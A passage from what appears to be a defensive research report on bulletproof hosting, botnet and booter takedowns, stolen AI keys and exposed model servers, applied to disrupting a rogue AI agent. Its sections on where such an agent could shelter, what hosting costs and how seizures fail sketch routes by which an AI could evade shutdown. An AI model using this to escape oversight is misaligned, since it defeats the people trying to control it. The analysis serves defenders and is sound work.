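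Prices depended on the risk. A small virtual server for pirated films or dubious investment schemes cost about $10 a month, while hosting for malware, phishing or botnets cost between $30 and $800. One service quoted $650 for a server with protection against Spamhaus, the blocklist organisation.

Hosts also hide behind several names and companies. Aeza Group, a Russian host, leased IP addresses to criminals through a British branch, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, from July 2025. The administrator of First VPN Service, which sold ransomware gangs connections that hid their location, used false identities to rent servers from companies that might otherwise have refused him, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against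 Americans*, from 2026.

Alrwais and colleagues built a program to detect resold address blocks automatically, using public records of who holds each block and historical DNS data, such as how quickly domain names appeared and disappeared. In tests on labelled examples, it found 98% of the malicious blocks, and 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were not malicious. They then ran it on the whole address space between December 2015 and August 2016 and found about 39,000 malicious blocks on 3,200 networks.

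The program did worse outside those tests. The version used for the full scan detected only a third of the blocks in which the researchers had bought bulletproof servers, although some of those blocks were mostly legitimate. It was also slow. Blocks it detected after the first day of the scan had already existed for 130 days on average, while blocks that hosting companies withdrew had lasted only 120 days on average. A host that changed addresses at that rate could often move before the program detected it.

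### What the MaxiDed records showed

In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a bulletproof host registered in the Caribbean state of Dominica, and arrested two men. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed more than seven years of records from MaxiDed's seized servers. The records agreed with a police wiretap that had run for over two years, so they are probably genuine.

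MaxiDed had become a marketplace where fourteen outside merchants listed servers that belonged to legitimate hosting companies and ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse they would allow. MaxiDed dealt with the customers and took 20% of each sale. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, most of which presumably did not know what they were supplying. Public records showed a reseller for only 24% of a sample of servers from 22 reputable companies, so the detection method of Alrwais and colleagues would have missed most of these servers.

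Customers paid in advance, and they got no refund if the hosting company shut a server down early. The table shows how customers dealt with this risk.

| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median lease | Shut down early | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| Pirated files, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Relaying traffic, file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
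| Spam tools, gambling, counterfeit pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
| Scanning the internet for weaknesses | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Sending traffic with forged addresses | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

Servers that allowed forged addresses were shut down early at a rate of about 0.6% a day, compared with 0.17% a day for servers that allowed no abuse. These rates divide the share of servers shut down early by the length of the lease. The shares themselves were similar, but the riskiest customers took much shorter leases than those who had bought no permission for abuse. The comparison is rough because it ignores renewals and because some customers abused the second kind of server anyway. It suggests that abuse notices worked to some extent, and that customers coped by treating servers as disposable. Noroozian and colleagues concluded that "bulletproof" was the wrong word for such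 a business.

The service was also cheaper than its reputation suggested. Permission for abuse added 40% to the median price of a virtual server and 54% to that of a dedicated server. These markups are mostly for milder kinds of abuse, because MaxiDed did not publicly advertise botnet or malware hosting. When one of the researchers asked about such hosting in a live chat, the operator offered dedicated servers at "above 100" dollars, far below the $650 that Alrwais and colleagues had been quoted elsewhere.

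MaxiDed took in about $3.4 million between January 2011 and May 2018. After paying its suppliers, it had about $280,000 left to cover staff, offices and equipment. In 2017 it lost $306,000. The owners mainly made their money from DepFile, a file-sharing service that distributed child sexual abuse material, among other things. DepFile earned about $4.4 million and left nearly $400,000 in bills to MaxiDed unpaid, so the owners may have used MaxiDed partly to supply DepFile with servers.

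Noroozian and colleagues looked for weak points in the MaxiDed marketplace and found few. Half of the abuse-friendly servers sold came from 15 hosting companies, but merchants could have switched to hundreds of others. Two merchants supplied 89% of the abuse-friendly offers and would have been excellent targets, but nobody outside MaxiDed knew who they were. There was also no shortage to exploit, because customers bought only about a fifth of those offers. The researchers thought the best remaining options were to take down the marketplace or to raise its costs, because its profit margins were too thin to absorb a large increase.

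### Cutting off whole providers

Noroozian and colleagues name McColo, a Californian company, as a well-known example of the older kind of host, which runs its own network. These networks need other companies to carry their traffic to the rest of the internet, and twice in 2008 such companies cut off a notorious host. Atrivo, also Californian, lost its last connection in September. It found another supplier within days, but that company soon dropped it too.

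McColo followed in November. Several large spam botnets had their command servers there, and worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately. The following weekend, McColo got back online for a few hours through another supplier, which gave some botnet operators time to start moving. By about March 2009, roughly four months after the shutdown, McColo's customers had recovered and spam had returned to its earlier level, although the company itself was gone.

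Nobody could have disconnected MaxiDed in the same way, because it had no network. Its shutdown probably did little harm to the merchants, who lost some outstanding payments but could sell through another marketplace. Governments have since turned to sanctions, which forbid companies in their countries from dealing with a host.

In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host used by ransomware gangs, and Dutch police took more than 100 of its servers offline the same week. There seem to be no published figures on how quickly its customers found new hosting.

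After the July 2025 sanctions on Aeza, the company changed its branding and built new infrastructure, The Record reported. It moved IP addresses to Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, according to *Coordinated sanctions hit Russian bulletproof hosting providers enabling top ransomware Ops* (Paganini, 2025). The United States added Hypercore to its sanctions list on 19 November, so Aeza had replaced at least part of its infrastructure in under five months, and possibly much sooner. Britain did not sanction Aeza Group itself until the same day, as the UK government's notice shows, so until then a British company could supply Aeza without breaking British sanctions on it.

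The November sanctions mainly targeted Media Land, another Russian host, along with three of its leaders and three affiliated businesses, according to the Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). Media Land's general director was already well known as "Yalishanda". Krebs on Security's *Meet the World’s Biggest ‘Bulletproof’ Hoster* (2019) described clues to his identity and reported that he had by then been in business for at least a decade. In the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), deputy director Paul Foster predicted that the sanctions would make it harder for criminals to plan, launch and profit from their schemes. No published measurement seems to show whether they did.

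The newest case is Virtualine, which also traded as Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech. The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) announced the seizure of its domain name on 27 October 2026. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia had complained in January about a forum that Virtualine hosted, and that the company did not stop hosting it. The seizure, about nine months later, removed the site where Virtualine found customers, but not necessarily any of its servers. It is too early to tell whether the business will return under one of its other names.

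*Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026), published the day after the Virtualine announcement, reported that Dutch police had instead taken dozens of servers from a data centre used by an unnamed bulletproof host. They also obtained information on more than 3,000 customers and began looking for them. That information may prove more useful than the interruption, since a customer can move to a new host in days but would still be known to the police.

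Cutting off a bulletproof host can stop a great deal of harm at once, but its customers or the provider itself often return within months. This pattern has been fairly consistent since 2008, which suggests that defenders should expect only modest results from cutting off a host that shelters a rogue AI agent. They would need to use the interruption to find where the agent goes next.

### Whether the country or the provider matters more

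Jurisdictional arbitrage means choosing a country or registrar because it acts slowly. Moore and Clayton documented an early example in the rock-phish gang, whose stock of working domain names grew through March 2007. They attributed most of the growth to .hk names that the gang had bought from a single registrar, which was slow to suspend them. The gang kept buying new names while the old ones still worked, perhaps because spam filters had started to recognise the old ones.

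One registrar accounted for much of the slow response in Hong Kong. Inexperience is the most likely explanation, since later .hk domains came down faster.

Moore and Clayton measured how long phishing pages stayed up on five free web hosts between February and June 2007, and their figures allow a more direct comparison.

| Free host | Phishing sites | Mean uptime | Median uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
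| yahoo.com | 174 | 24 hours | 7 hours |
| doramail | 155 | 33 hours | 18 hours |
| pochta.ru | 1,253 | 34 hours | 17 hours |
| alice.it | 159 | 52 hours | 19 hours |
| by.ru | 254 | 53 hours | 38 hours |

The median for by.ru was more than twice that for pochta.ru, although both used Russia's domain ending. Pochta.ru was slightly faster than alice.it, an Italian host. Nearly all the pages on the four slower hosts imitated eBay, so which company was imitated can't explain much of the difference in speed among them. It could partly explain why Yahoo was faster, because the pages Yahoo hosted imitated a wider range of companies.

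Alice.it also changed during the study. Phishing pages first appeared there in April, and the host removed none until early May, after which it removed them promptly. The improvement came from someone at the company learning what phishing was, presumably not from a change in Italian law.

Later figures for free website builders also show that removal rates can differ widely within one country. Weebly and WordPress are both American, but Weebly removed most of the phishing pages reported to it and WordPress removed hardly any.

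Official British figures give some support to the opposite view. The National Cyber Security Centre began paying for phishing takedowns in 2016. The median uptime of phishing sites hosted in Britain fell from about a day in 2016 to about 3 hours in 2017. For sites anywhere in the world that imitated the British government, it fell from nearly two days to about 10 hours. Sites abroad probably did take longer to remove, although the two groups also differed in which organisations they imitated. But the worldwide figure fell by about three quarters in one year, which a change in foreign laws is unlikely to explain, so the persistence of whoever sent the takedown requests made more difference than the country where a site was hosted.

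Borders matter more when a request has to go through foreign authorities, as with the child sexual abuse images that Britain's hotline reported abroad. They also matter when local authorities don't care about the harm. Russia tolerated Aeza's ransomware customers, but Russian police arrested two of Aeza's owners over an online drug market that the company hosted. A country with a reputation for slow responses may be quick to remove what it considers harmful. *INFERMAL* summarises a study which found that most registrars in China suspended gambling and adult domains within 24 hours of a report.

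Phishers do not seem to choose registrars mainly for being slow to remove domains. INFERMAL's statistical model linked each dollar off the price of a domain to 49% more malicious registrations, and restrictions on who could register to 63% fewer, but found that removal times had little effect. The researchers suggest that even a short-lived phishing site can pay for itself. The model may understate the effect of removal times, because the data left out the most neglected domains, many of which were probably at slow registrars. The Avalanche gang did choose registrars for slowness, testing them and abandoning the quick ones.

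Having a host that is slow or unwilling to act on takedown notices would probably matter more to a self-hosted AI agent than to most phishers. A phishing site can succeed in an afternoon, but an agent that needs to earn money or complete a long task would lose more from an interruption. If so, these hosts would attract a larger share of rogue AI deployments than of phishing sites. Defenders could prepare by finding out which providers ignore notices. This would be more useful than a list of risky countries, which would include many cooperative companies and miss some unhelpful ones at home.

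### Accelerators on bulletproof terms

There seems to be no published case of a host renting out accelerators on bulletproof terms, and nothing comparable to the MaxiDed records. Anonymous rental is more realistic. Some online marketplaces let owners rent their accelerators to strangers for cryptocurrency, with few identity checks. But the marketplace or the owner can still disconnect a customer without knowing their name, so the hosting is bulletproof only if they refuse to.

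A state could also shelter an AI deployment by refusing requests from abroad. Russia's tolerance of Media Land shows that this is possible for ordinary servers, but no public case involves a rogue AI agent.

Such a business may still be possible despite the lack of evidence. Until recently criminals had little use for large numbers of accelerators, so few hosts would have had a reason to offer them. Costs are a better guide to whether the business could grow. The rest of this comparison is an inference from MaxiDed's accounts and approximate hardware prices.

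Suppose an accelerator rents for $2 an hour. A trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 of them, and running those for a 730-hour month costs

25 × $2 × 730 = $36,500.

MaxiDed, one of the biggest known bulletproof hosting businesses, averaged about $38,000 a month in total revenue. A single large rogue AI deployment would therefore have nearly doubled its revenue.

Treating servers as disposable would also become expensive. MaxiDed's riskiest customers lost a median of 6 prepaid days when a hosting company shut down their servers, worth about $34 at the median price. Six days of the 25 accelerators would cost $7,200. Hourly billing would avoid most of that loss, but the deployment would still have to find replacements.

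A host that owned its accelerators would face a bigger risk. A server with eight high-end accelerators has typically cost around $300,000, more than MaxiDed's recorded profit over seven years. If the machines in Limburg had been servers like this, losing dozens of them would have cost the owner over $7 million. These servers are also harder to hide. Each can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a large deployment needs a data centre with enough power and cooling, and somebody there will know which customer has the equipment. Manufacturers and dealers also keep sales records, partly because of export rules.

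The main weakness of this argument is that MaxiDed owned almost nothing. Its merchants resold other companies' servers, and a merchant with a convincing false identity could try the same with accelerators from a legitimate cloud company. The cloud company would pay for the hardware, and the agent would be one more paying customer. But the cloud company would have no wish to protect the agent and could disconnect it. Defenders would find it difficult to get past the reseller to the cloud company, preferably without sending a notice that the reseller forwards to its customer. MaxiDed's records include abuse notices that it had forwarded to customers.

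The cost argument is also much weaker for small models. A model with 8 billion parameters fits on one accelerator, which would cost about $1,460 a month at the same rate. A compressed version can run slowly on an ordinary server like those MaxiDed rented out for $146. Existing bulletproof hosts could shelter an agent of that size, or the relays of a larger one.

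## Seizing botnets and what came back

A botnet's command server is a more valuable target than most machines at a bulletproof host, because thousands of hijacked computers may depend on it. If the operator loses the server, those computers stay infected but receive no new instructions.

### The steps of a botnet takedown

Defenders first work out how the hijacked machines reach their operator, either by examining the malware's code or by running it on an isolated machine and recording the addresses it contacts. They also need to find the backup servers, because an operator with one working server can use it to send every machine a new list of addresses.

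Investigators then need legal authority over each server and domain name, which may mean going to courts in several countries. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation, helps with this in Operation Endgame, a series of international seizures that began in 2024. According to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), the agency brought the authorities together to plan the June 2026 round and set up a communication channel for the week of the seizures.

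The seizures should happen at almost the same moment, so that the operator has no time to move. Police may remove the servers or take control of them. Defenders can also use sinkholing, which redirects the hijacked machines to a server that defenders control, usually by taking over the domain names that the malware contacts. That server's logs then show the machines' IP addresses.

The last step is to clean the infected machines. Internet providers can match the logged addresses to customers and warn them, but the malware usually stays until the customer or an automatic update removes it.

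### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. It appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed weeks earlier. About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009, according to an estimate in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could generate the same list and needed to register only one name to send new instructions, so defenders had to block all of them.

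*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) recounts that a small company called Support Intelligence at first registered 500 Conficker domain names a day at its own expense. In February 2009, Microsoft, ICANN, domain registries, antivirus companies and academic researchers announced a joint effort, later known as the Conficker Working Group. Researchers calculated the names in advance, and the registries blocked anyone else from registering them.

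The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day under about 110 endings, starting on 1 April. The group had less than three weeks to organise the blocking. ICANN staff sent each national registry a list of the names to block, but Piscitello reports that some refused to act without a court order.

The group blocked most of the names, but small errors on two occasions in March let the botnet's author reach part of it. Nearly a million computers switched to the new version, which could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April, some of the computers received a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought it.

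Members of the group told The Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the botnet out of its author's control and their biggest failure was leaving the worm on the infected computers. They couldn't use the botnet's update system to delete the worm, because Conficker accepted only updates signed with a secret key that presumably only its author had.

Asghari and colleagues measured the cleanup of Conficker in 62 countries, using sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014. The attackers had abandoned the worm early on, so the records mostly show how fast people removed it. In most countries, the number of infected machines kept rising until around the end of 2010, nearly two years after the sinkholing began. The worm searched for new machines without instructions, so cutting off its author did not stop it from spreading.

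After the peak, the number of infections fell at a steady rate. In the median country, the rate was 0.009 a week, which gives:

share still infected after a year = e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 63%

time for infections to halve = ln 2 / 0.009 ≈ 77 weeks

Nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker six years after the sinkholing. In many countries, the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims seem to have replaced their computers later than most people did.

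About seven countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster there than elsewhere, but with so few programmes, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. Some providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous.

The machines were still vulnerable to other attacks. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15% of the IP addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat, also appeared in Conficker's records. Machines can share or change addresses, and comparing the records day by day lowers the overlap to 6%. Even 6% is high, given that each botnet had infected only a small percentage of internet users.

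### Botnets without a central server

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine keeps a list of other infected machines and exchanges instructions with them, so there is no central server to seize. Mozi, which has infected routers, video recorders and similar devices since 2019, also stores a copy of its malware on every device. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found 165,989 addresses that distributed Mozi's malware, compared with seven for another active botnet they examined.

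In late 2023, somebody sent devices in the Mozi botnet an update that replaced the malware with a harmless program. It is unclear whether the botnet's creators or the Chinese authorities sent it. In 2025, Mohammed and colleagues still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Earlier studies had counted between 10,000 and 20,000, but the studies used different methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the botnet the update removed.

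Half of the infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, yet the total stayed roughly stable, so new infections must have replaced old ones at about the same rate. The researchers saw no new instructions or versions of the malware in that time, which suggests Mozi was probably spreading without anyone controlling it.

Even this design has weak points. Only 83 devices, or 0.02% of the network, stayed active throughout the measurements, and 71% of the other devices had listed at least one of them as a contact. Mohammed and colleagues suggest removing such devices or filling the contact lists with false entries, which could stop infected devices from finding each other. They did not test either method, and a device that had lost its contacts could still infect others because it carries its own copy of the malware.

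### Emotet, Lumma Stealer and Operation Endgame

Emotet was a botnet that delivered other criminals' malware. In January 2021, police in several countries took over its command servers, and in April they used its update system to remove the malware from infected computers. This avoided the slow cleanup that had followed the Conficker operation. But by November Emotet was back, after another botnet, TrickBot, installed new copies on machines TrickBot already controlled. Some of the people behind Emotet still had its code and useful partners.

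Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals could rent, recovered even faster. In May 2025, Microsoft and several governments seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. By July, Lumma's activity had returned to roughly its usual level, according to the security company Trend Micro.

Operation Endgame targets many kinds of malware, particularly those that give ransomware gangs their first access to a victim's network. In its first round, in May 2024, police arrested four people, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domains (Fortune, 2024). A year later they took down about 300 more servers, according to Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (2025). SecuringIndustry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* reports that this second round targeted new versions of the malware and successor groups that had appeared since the first.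 DanaBot, one of the programs hit in that round, had resurfaced by the November 2025 round, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

The two rounds in 2026 show more clearly how quickly operators can rebuild. In June, the authorities took down 326 servers and 142 domains belonging to three malware services, including StealC, another password stealer. According to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026), the latest round, announced on 12 November, took down 235 servers and 257 domains. StealC accounted for 102 of those servers.

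The Dutch police explain the StealC figure in *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026). They had watched continuously for new StealC servers since June, and by November they and their partners had taken down 102, or about five a week over twenty weeks. The numbers don't show how many victims this protected, but it probably limited the damage more than waiting for the next joint operation would have.

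The seizures also produced money and information. Albanian Daily News' *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (2026) reports that investigators flagged over €41 million in criminal cryptocurrency in June 2026, restricting its use. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* describes how police used a seized database to pursue botnet customers. Such losses may hurt operators more than losing replaceable servers. There seem to be no published measurements of how far Endgame reduced infections.

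### The takedown of DDoS-for-hire services

Researchers have measured the effects much better for services that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. These services, known as booters, cost as little as a few dollars a month and take little technical skill to use.

In December 2018, the FBI seized the domains of 15 booters. Three days later, one of the booters had a new domain among the million most visited websites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that the operator had registered the new domain that June and left it unused until after the seizure. The researchers' old customer login still worked on the new site, so the operator had evidently kept the customer records.

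Police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022, seizing 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. They seized another 13 domains, belonging to 11 booters, on 5 May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues worked with the police and hosted the warning page that visitors to the seized sites saw. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) combines the page's traffic records with four sets of attack counts, estimates of web traffic, and discussions on a hacking forum and Telegram.

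Of the 48 services seized in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 from the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. The median time operators took to get a replacement site working after registering its domain fell from 8 hours in the first wave to 2 in the second.

Customers were slower to return than the sites. The sites that came back after the first wave attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the seized sites had before. Attacks fell much less than visits did. The table shows approximate weekly attack counts around the first wave and the estimated drop, adjusted for the underlying trend and time of year.

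| Source of the counts | Before | After | Estimated drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% (3–62%) |
| AmpPot decoy servers | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% (13–63%) |
| Alerts from NETSCOUT's customers, UDP attacks only | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% (4–26%) |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% (5–20%) |

UDP is a way of sending data that makes it easy to forge the sender's address, and booters often use it. The estimated drops come from the researchers' statistical models of the logarithm of the weekly count, in which a coefficient b corresponds to a drop of 1 − e^b. For Hopscotch, b was −0.499, so the drop was about 39%.

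Vu and colleagues put the overall drop at 20–40%, and it lasted at most about six weeks. This may overstate the takedown's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four sources also recorded a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four sources.

Attacks recovered even though many of the seized sites stayed closed or had few visitors. The researchers attribute the recovery mainly to small new booters. Two large services that together reported more than half of all attacks also stayed in business through both waves, so people who wanted to buy attacks could still find a seller.

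Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that repeated takedowns are still worthwhile, because turning booters from casual tools for teenagers and gamers into niche services for more committed criminals would be a success.

### Whether arrests work better

Seizures leave the operators free to start again, so arrests might work better. The booter takedowns weakly support this. US authorities charged six people around the first wave and British police arrested another, and nearly half of the seized services never returned. Vu and colleagues report no arrests with the second wave, and every service came back.

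The difference may have little to do with arrests, though. Nine of the 11 services in the second wave had already come back after the first, so their operators were unusually persistent. Some operators who were not arrested also gave up. At least one offered the source code for sale, and another looked for freelance programming work.

Operation Endgame led to four arrests in 2024, but they did not prevent successor groups from appearing within a year. In 2011, the FBI and its partners arrested several people linked to the fake antivirus scheme, but Conficker infections took years to decline.

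Exposing the people behind a malware operation may also reduce its activity. In autumn 2025, Trend Micro linked a fall in Lumma Stealer's activity to the publication of personal details about its alleged operators. The operators had recovered from the seizure of their domains only a few months earlier. Trend Micro also reported that customers were moving to rival programs, including StealC.

Discouraging customers can be cheap. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries kept increasing. The apparent effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. The evidence comes from comparing countries rather than from a controlled experiment, but the effect lasted longer than the six weeks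 that followed the seizure of 48 booters.

If an AI agent ran without a human operator, police would have nobody to arrest. Arresting an operator might not stop the agent either, since the Mozi botnet kept spreading with apparently nobody running it. Police would still need to find the agent's machines, and if its weights were openly published, other people could run the same model. These are inferences, since no rogue AI deployment has yet been the target of a seizure like these.

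### What defenders could seize from an AI agent

The most successful operations all relied on a channel that the harmful system needed or accepted. The Conficker group controlled the domain names that infected machines contacted, and police used Emotet's servers to remove its malware. Mozi's removal program arrived through the botnet's update system. The booter takedowns relied on a different kind of channel, the domain names that customers used to find the services. Any conclusion about AI is an inference from these cases.

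An agent that sends its requests to a remote model has a similar channel. If the company that runs the model stops answering, the agent can't continue its work. This would interrupt the agent more completely than sinkholing interrupted Conficker, whose machines kept infecting others without instructions.

The company could also copy the most useful part of a sinkhole by keeping its model endpoint reachable, refusing to do any work for the agent, and recording where the requests come from. If the agent ran on many hijacked machines and did not hide them behind relays, those records would help defenders find and warn the machines' owners.

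Cutting the channel would leave the agent's program, stolen passwords and hijacked machines in place, as most botnet seizures do. The operator could then connect the program to another model. If the program already had a list of backup models, defenders would have to close every endpoint on it while the agent would need only one, a problem similar to the one posed by Conficker's list of domains. The Conficker group had to find the right contacts during the emergency. AI companies could avoid this by agreeing in advance how to alert each other to such an agent.

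A self-hosted agent with its own copy of the weights does not need instructions from an outside server. If several copies coordinate through a shared server, seizing it could separate them and reveal their addresses, but each copy could keep running alone. The copies might also accept updates from their operator, but defenders could use the update channel only if they gained control of it, and a secret signing key like Conficker's could keep them out.

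Mozi is the closest comparison to a rogue AI deployment, since every infected device has what it needs to spread. But an agent that runs on a large model could not run on home routers as Mozi does, so defenders should have fewer machines to find. They would have to disconnect those machines individually and keep watching for replacements, as the Dutch police did with StealC.

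## Misused accounts, stolen keys and exposed model servers

Defenders have to disconnect an agent's machines one at a time only when the agent's operator controls those machines. When an attacker uses a model that someone else runs, through an account, a stolen key or an unprotected server, the speed of removal depends mostly on how soon someone notices the misuse and how many owners have to act.

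### Account bans

An AI company can run classifiers on the requests it receives to detect signs of fraud, hacking or other forbidden uses, and have staff investigate flagged accounts. When it bans a customer, it closes the account and revokes the keys. The model endpoint checks the key on every request, so it should start refusing the customer's requests within minutes, wherever the customer's machines are.

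Recognising the misuse takes longer. Nobody seems to have systematically measured the time from first misuse to ban, but Anthropic gave some dates for two cases it disclosed in 2025. In August it described a Chinese hacking group that had used its Claude models during a nine-month campaign against organisations in Vietnam. In November it said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had directed Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic noticed that activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

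The ten days don't include the time before detection. The nine months cover the whole campaign, and individual accounts may have been open for less time. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Still, both periods are far longer than the minutes it takes to revoke a key, so detection and investigation probably cause most of the delay. Some of the delay may be deliberate, because a company that closes one account before finding the others could warn the attacker.

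An attacker whose account is banned can open a new one or buy access from a reseller. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) mentions a "relay market" that sells discounted access to American models using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. The AI company then sees only the reseller's account, which may carry requests from many people. If the company bans that account, the reseller can presumably send the same requests through another, and the attacker may not notice.

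Attackers can also switch to another company's model. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an automated hacking tool that the security company Sysdig recorded in June 2026. The tool was using an unprotected server at the time, but its requests named at least seven models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Clark concluded that it could work with any of them. If one company had banned the tool's operator, the operator would have had to change little more than the settings to keep using it, unless the other companies had also learned what to look for.

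### Stolen keys

LLMjacking is the use of somebody else's access to a model without permission. Sysdig introduced the term in May 2024 for attacks with stolen cloud credentials, and estimated then that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. At that rate, a customer who noticed only when a 30-day bill arrived would owe about $1.4 million. Most losses are probably much smaller, since many accounts have spending limits.

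An AI company can revoke a stolen key as quickly as any other key. But the misuse appears under the name of a customer in good standing, and revoking the key also stops that customer's own software until someone installs a new key. The company therefore has a reason to ask the customer first, which takes time.

Many leaked keys remain usable for years. The security company GitGuardian reported in 2025 that about 70% of the working credentials it had found in public code in 2022 were still valid. That figure covers credentials of all kinds, and there seems to be no separate figure for AI keys. Leaked AI keys may stay valid for less time, because some AI companies automatically disable keys that turn up in public code.

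In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' keys to generate illicit content with its Azure OpenAI service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft revoked the access, the security news site teiss reports. It then also sued ten unidentified people on 19 December, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*.

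A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of the defendants on 27 February, seven months after the discovery. They came from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, some members of the network built tools to bypass the service's safeguards and others resold access. The buyers mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities. The sender of one email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single relay for stolen keys had more than 3,500 users, but seems to have been trying to incriminate a rival.

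Microsoft said the seizure had disrupted the group, citing members who had begun to blame each other. It gave no count of misuse before and after the seizure, so the case can't be compared with the booter seizures, which researchers measured in detail. The disruption may also have been incomplete. Microsoft's amended complaint alleges that one defendant ran a version of the group's relay software for Google's cloud service, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Microsoft could not revoke those keys. The defendant also kept the software's code in an online repository, where other people may have copied it.

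A similar business was still running when researchers exposed it. Cohen and Fogel report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026) that Pillar Security's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. They traced some of these sessions to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 AI providers at discounts of 40–60%. The marketplace typically tried to use a server two to eight hours after public scans.

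This marketplace accounted for only some of the 35,000 sessions. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate group looking for servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other software. The session total therefore measures general interest in exposed AI systems and is a poor measure of how much access the marketplace sold.

The marketplace offered access to more than 30 providers, so no single AI company could close it by revoking keys. The marketplace's own infrastructure may have been a better target. It had a domain name and accepted PayPal as well as cryptocurrency, so a registrar and a payment company could both have acted against it. Another abuse report to its bulletproof host in the Netherlands would probably have achieved little, because the host had already received thousands.

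### Who runs the exposed servers

Using an exposed model server requires no key. Many of these servers run Ollama, a free program for running openly published models on one's own machine. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password.

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that the security company and Censys, which maps the internet, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning (see also The Hacker News, January 2026). The table shows how often the scans recorded these servers, with some numbers calculated from the published shares.

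| Group of servers | Share of all servers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded once | 36% | 63,000 |
| Recorded more than 100 times | 13% | 23,000 |
| High capability, reachable 87% of the time on average | 3% | 5,000 |

The total of 175,108 counts every server that appeared at any time, so far fewer were available on a given day. The scans made 7.23 million observations, of which 76% came from the 23,000 most persistent servers:

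observations per persistent server = (0.76 × 7,230,000) / 23,000 ≈ 239

observations per day = 7,230,000 / 293 ≈ 24,700

An average of 239 observations in 293 days is consistent with scans that recorded each server about once a day. If the scans worked that way, roughly 25,000 servers were open on a typical day. Home internet addresses change, so the total may count some servers several times.

The ownership of the servers is less clear. By one classification, 56% were on the networks of telecom companies, including those that sell home internet connections. By another, 32% were on telecom or residential networks and 32% belonged to customers of the largest cloud companies. Neither telecom figure counts homes alone. SentinelOne could not classify the network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. A little over 30% of the servers were in China, more than in any other country.

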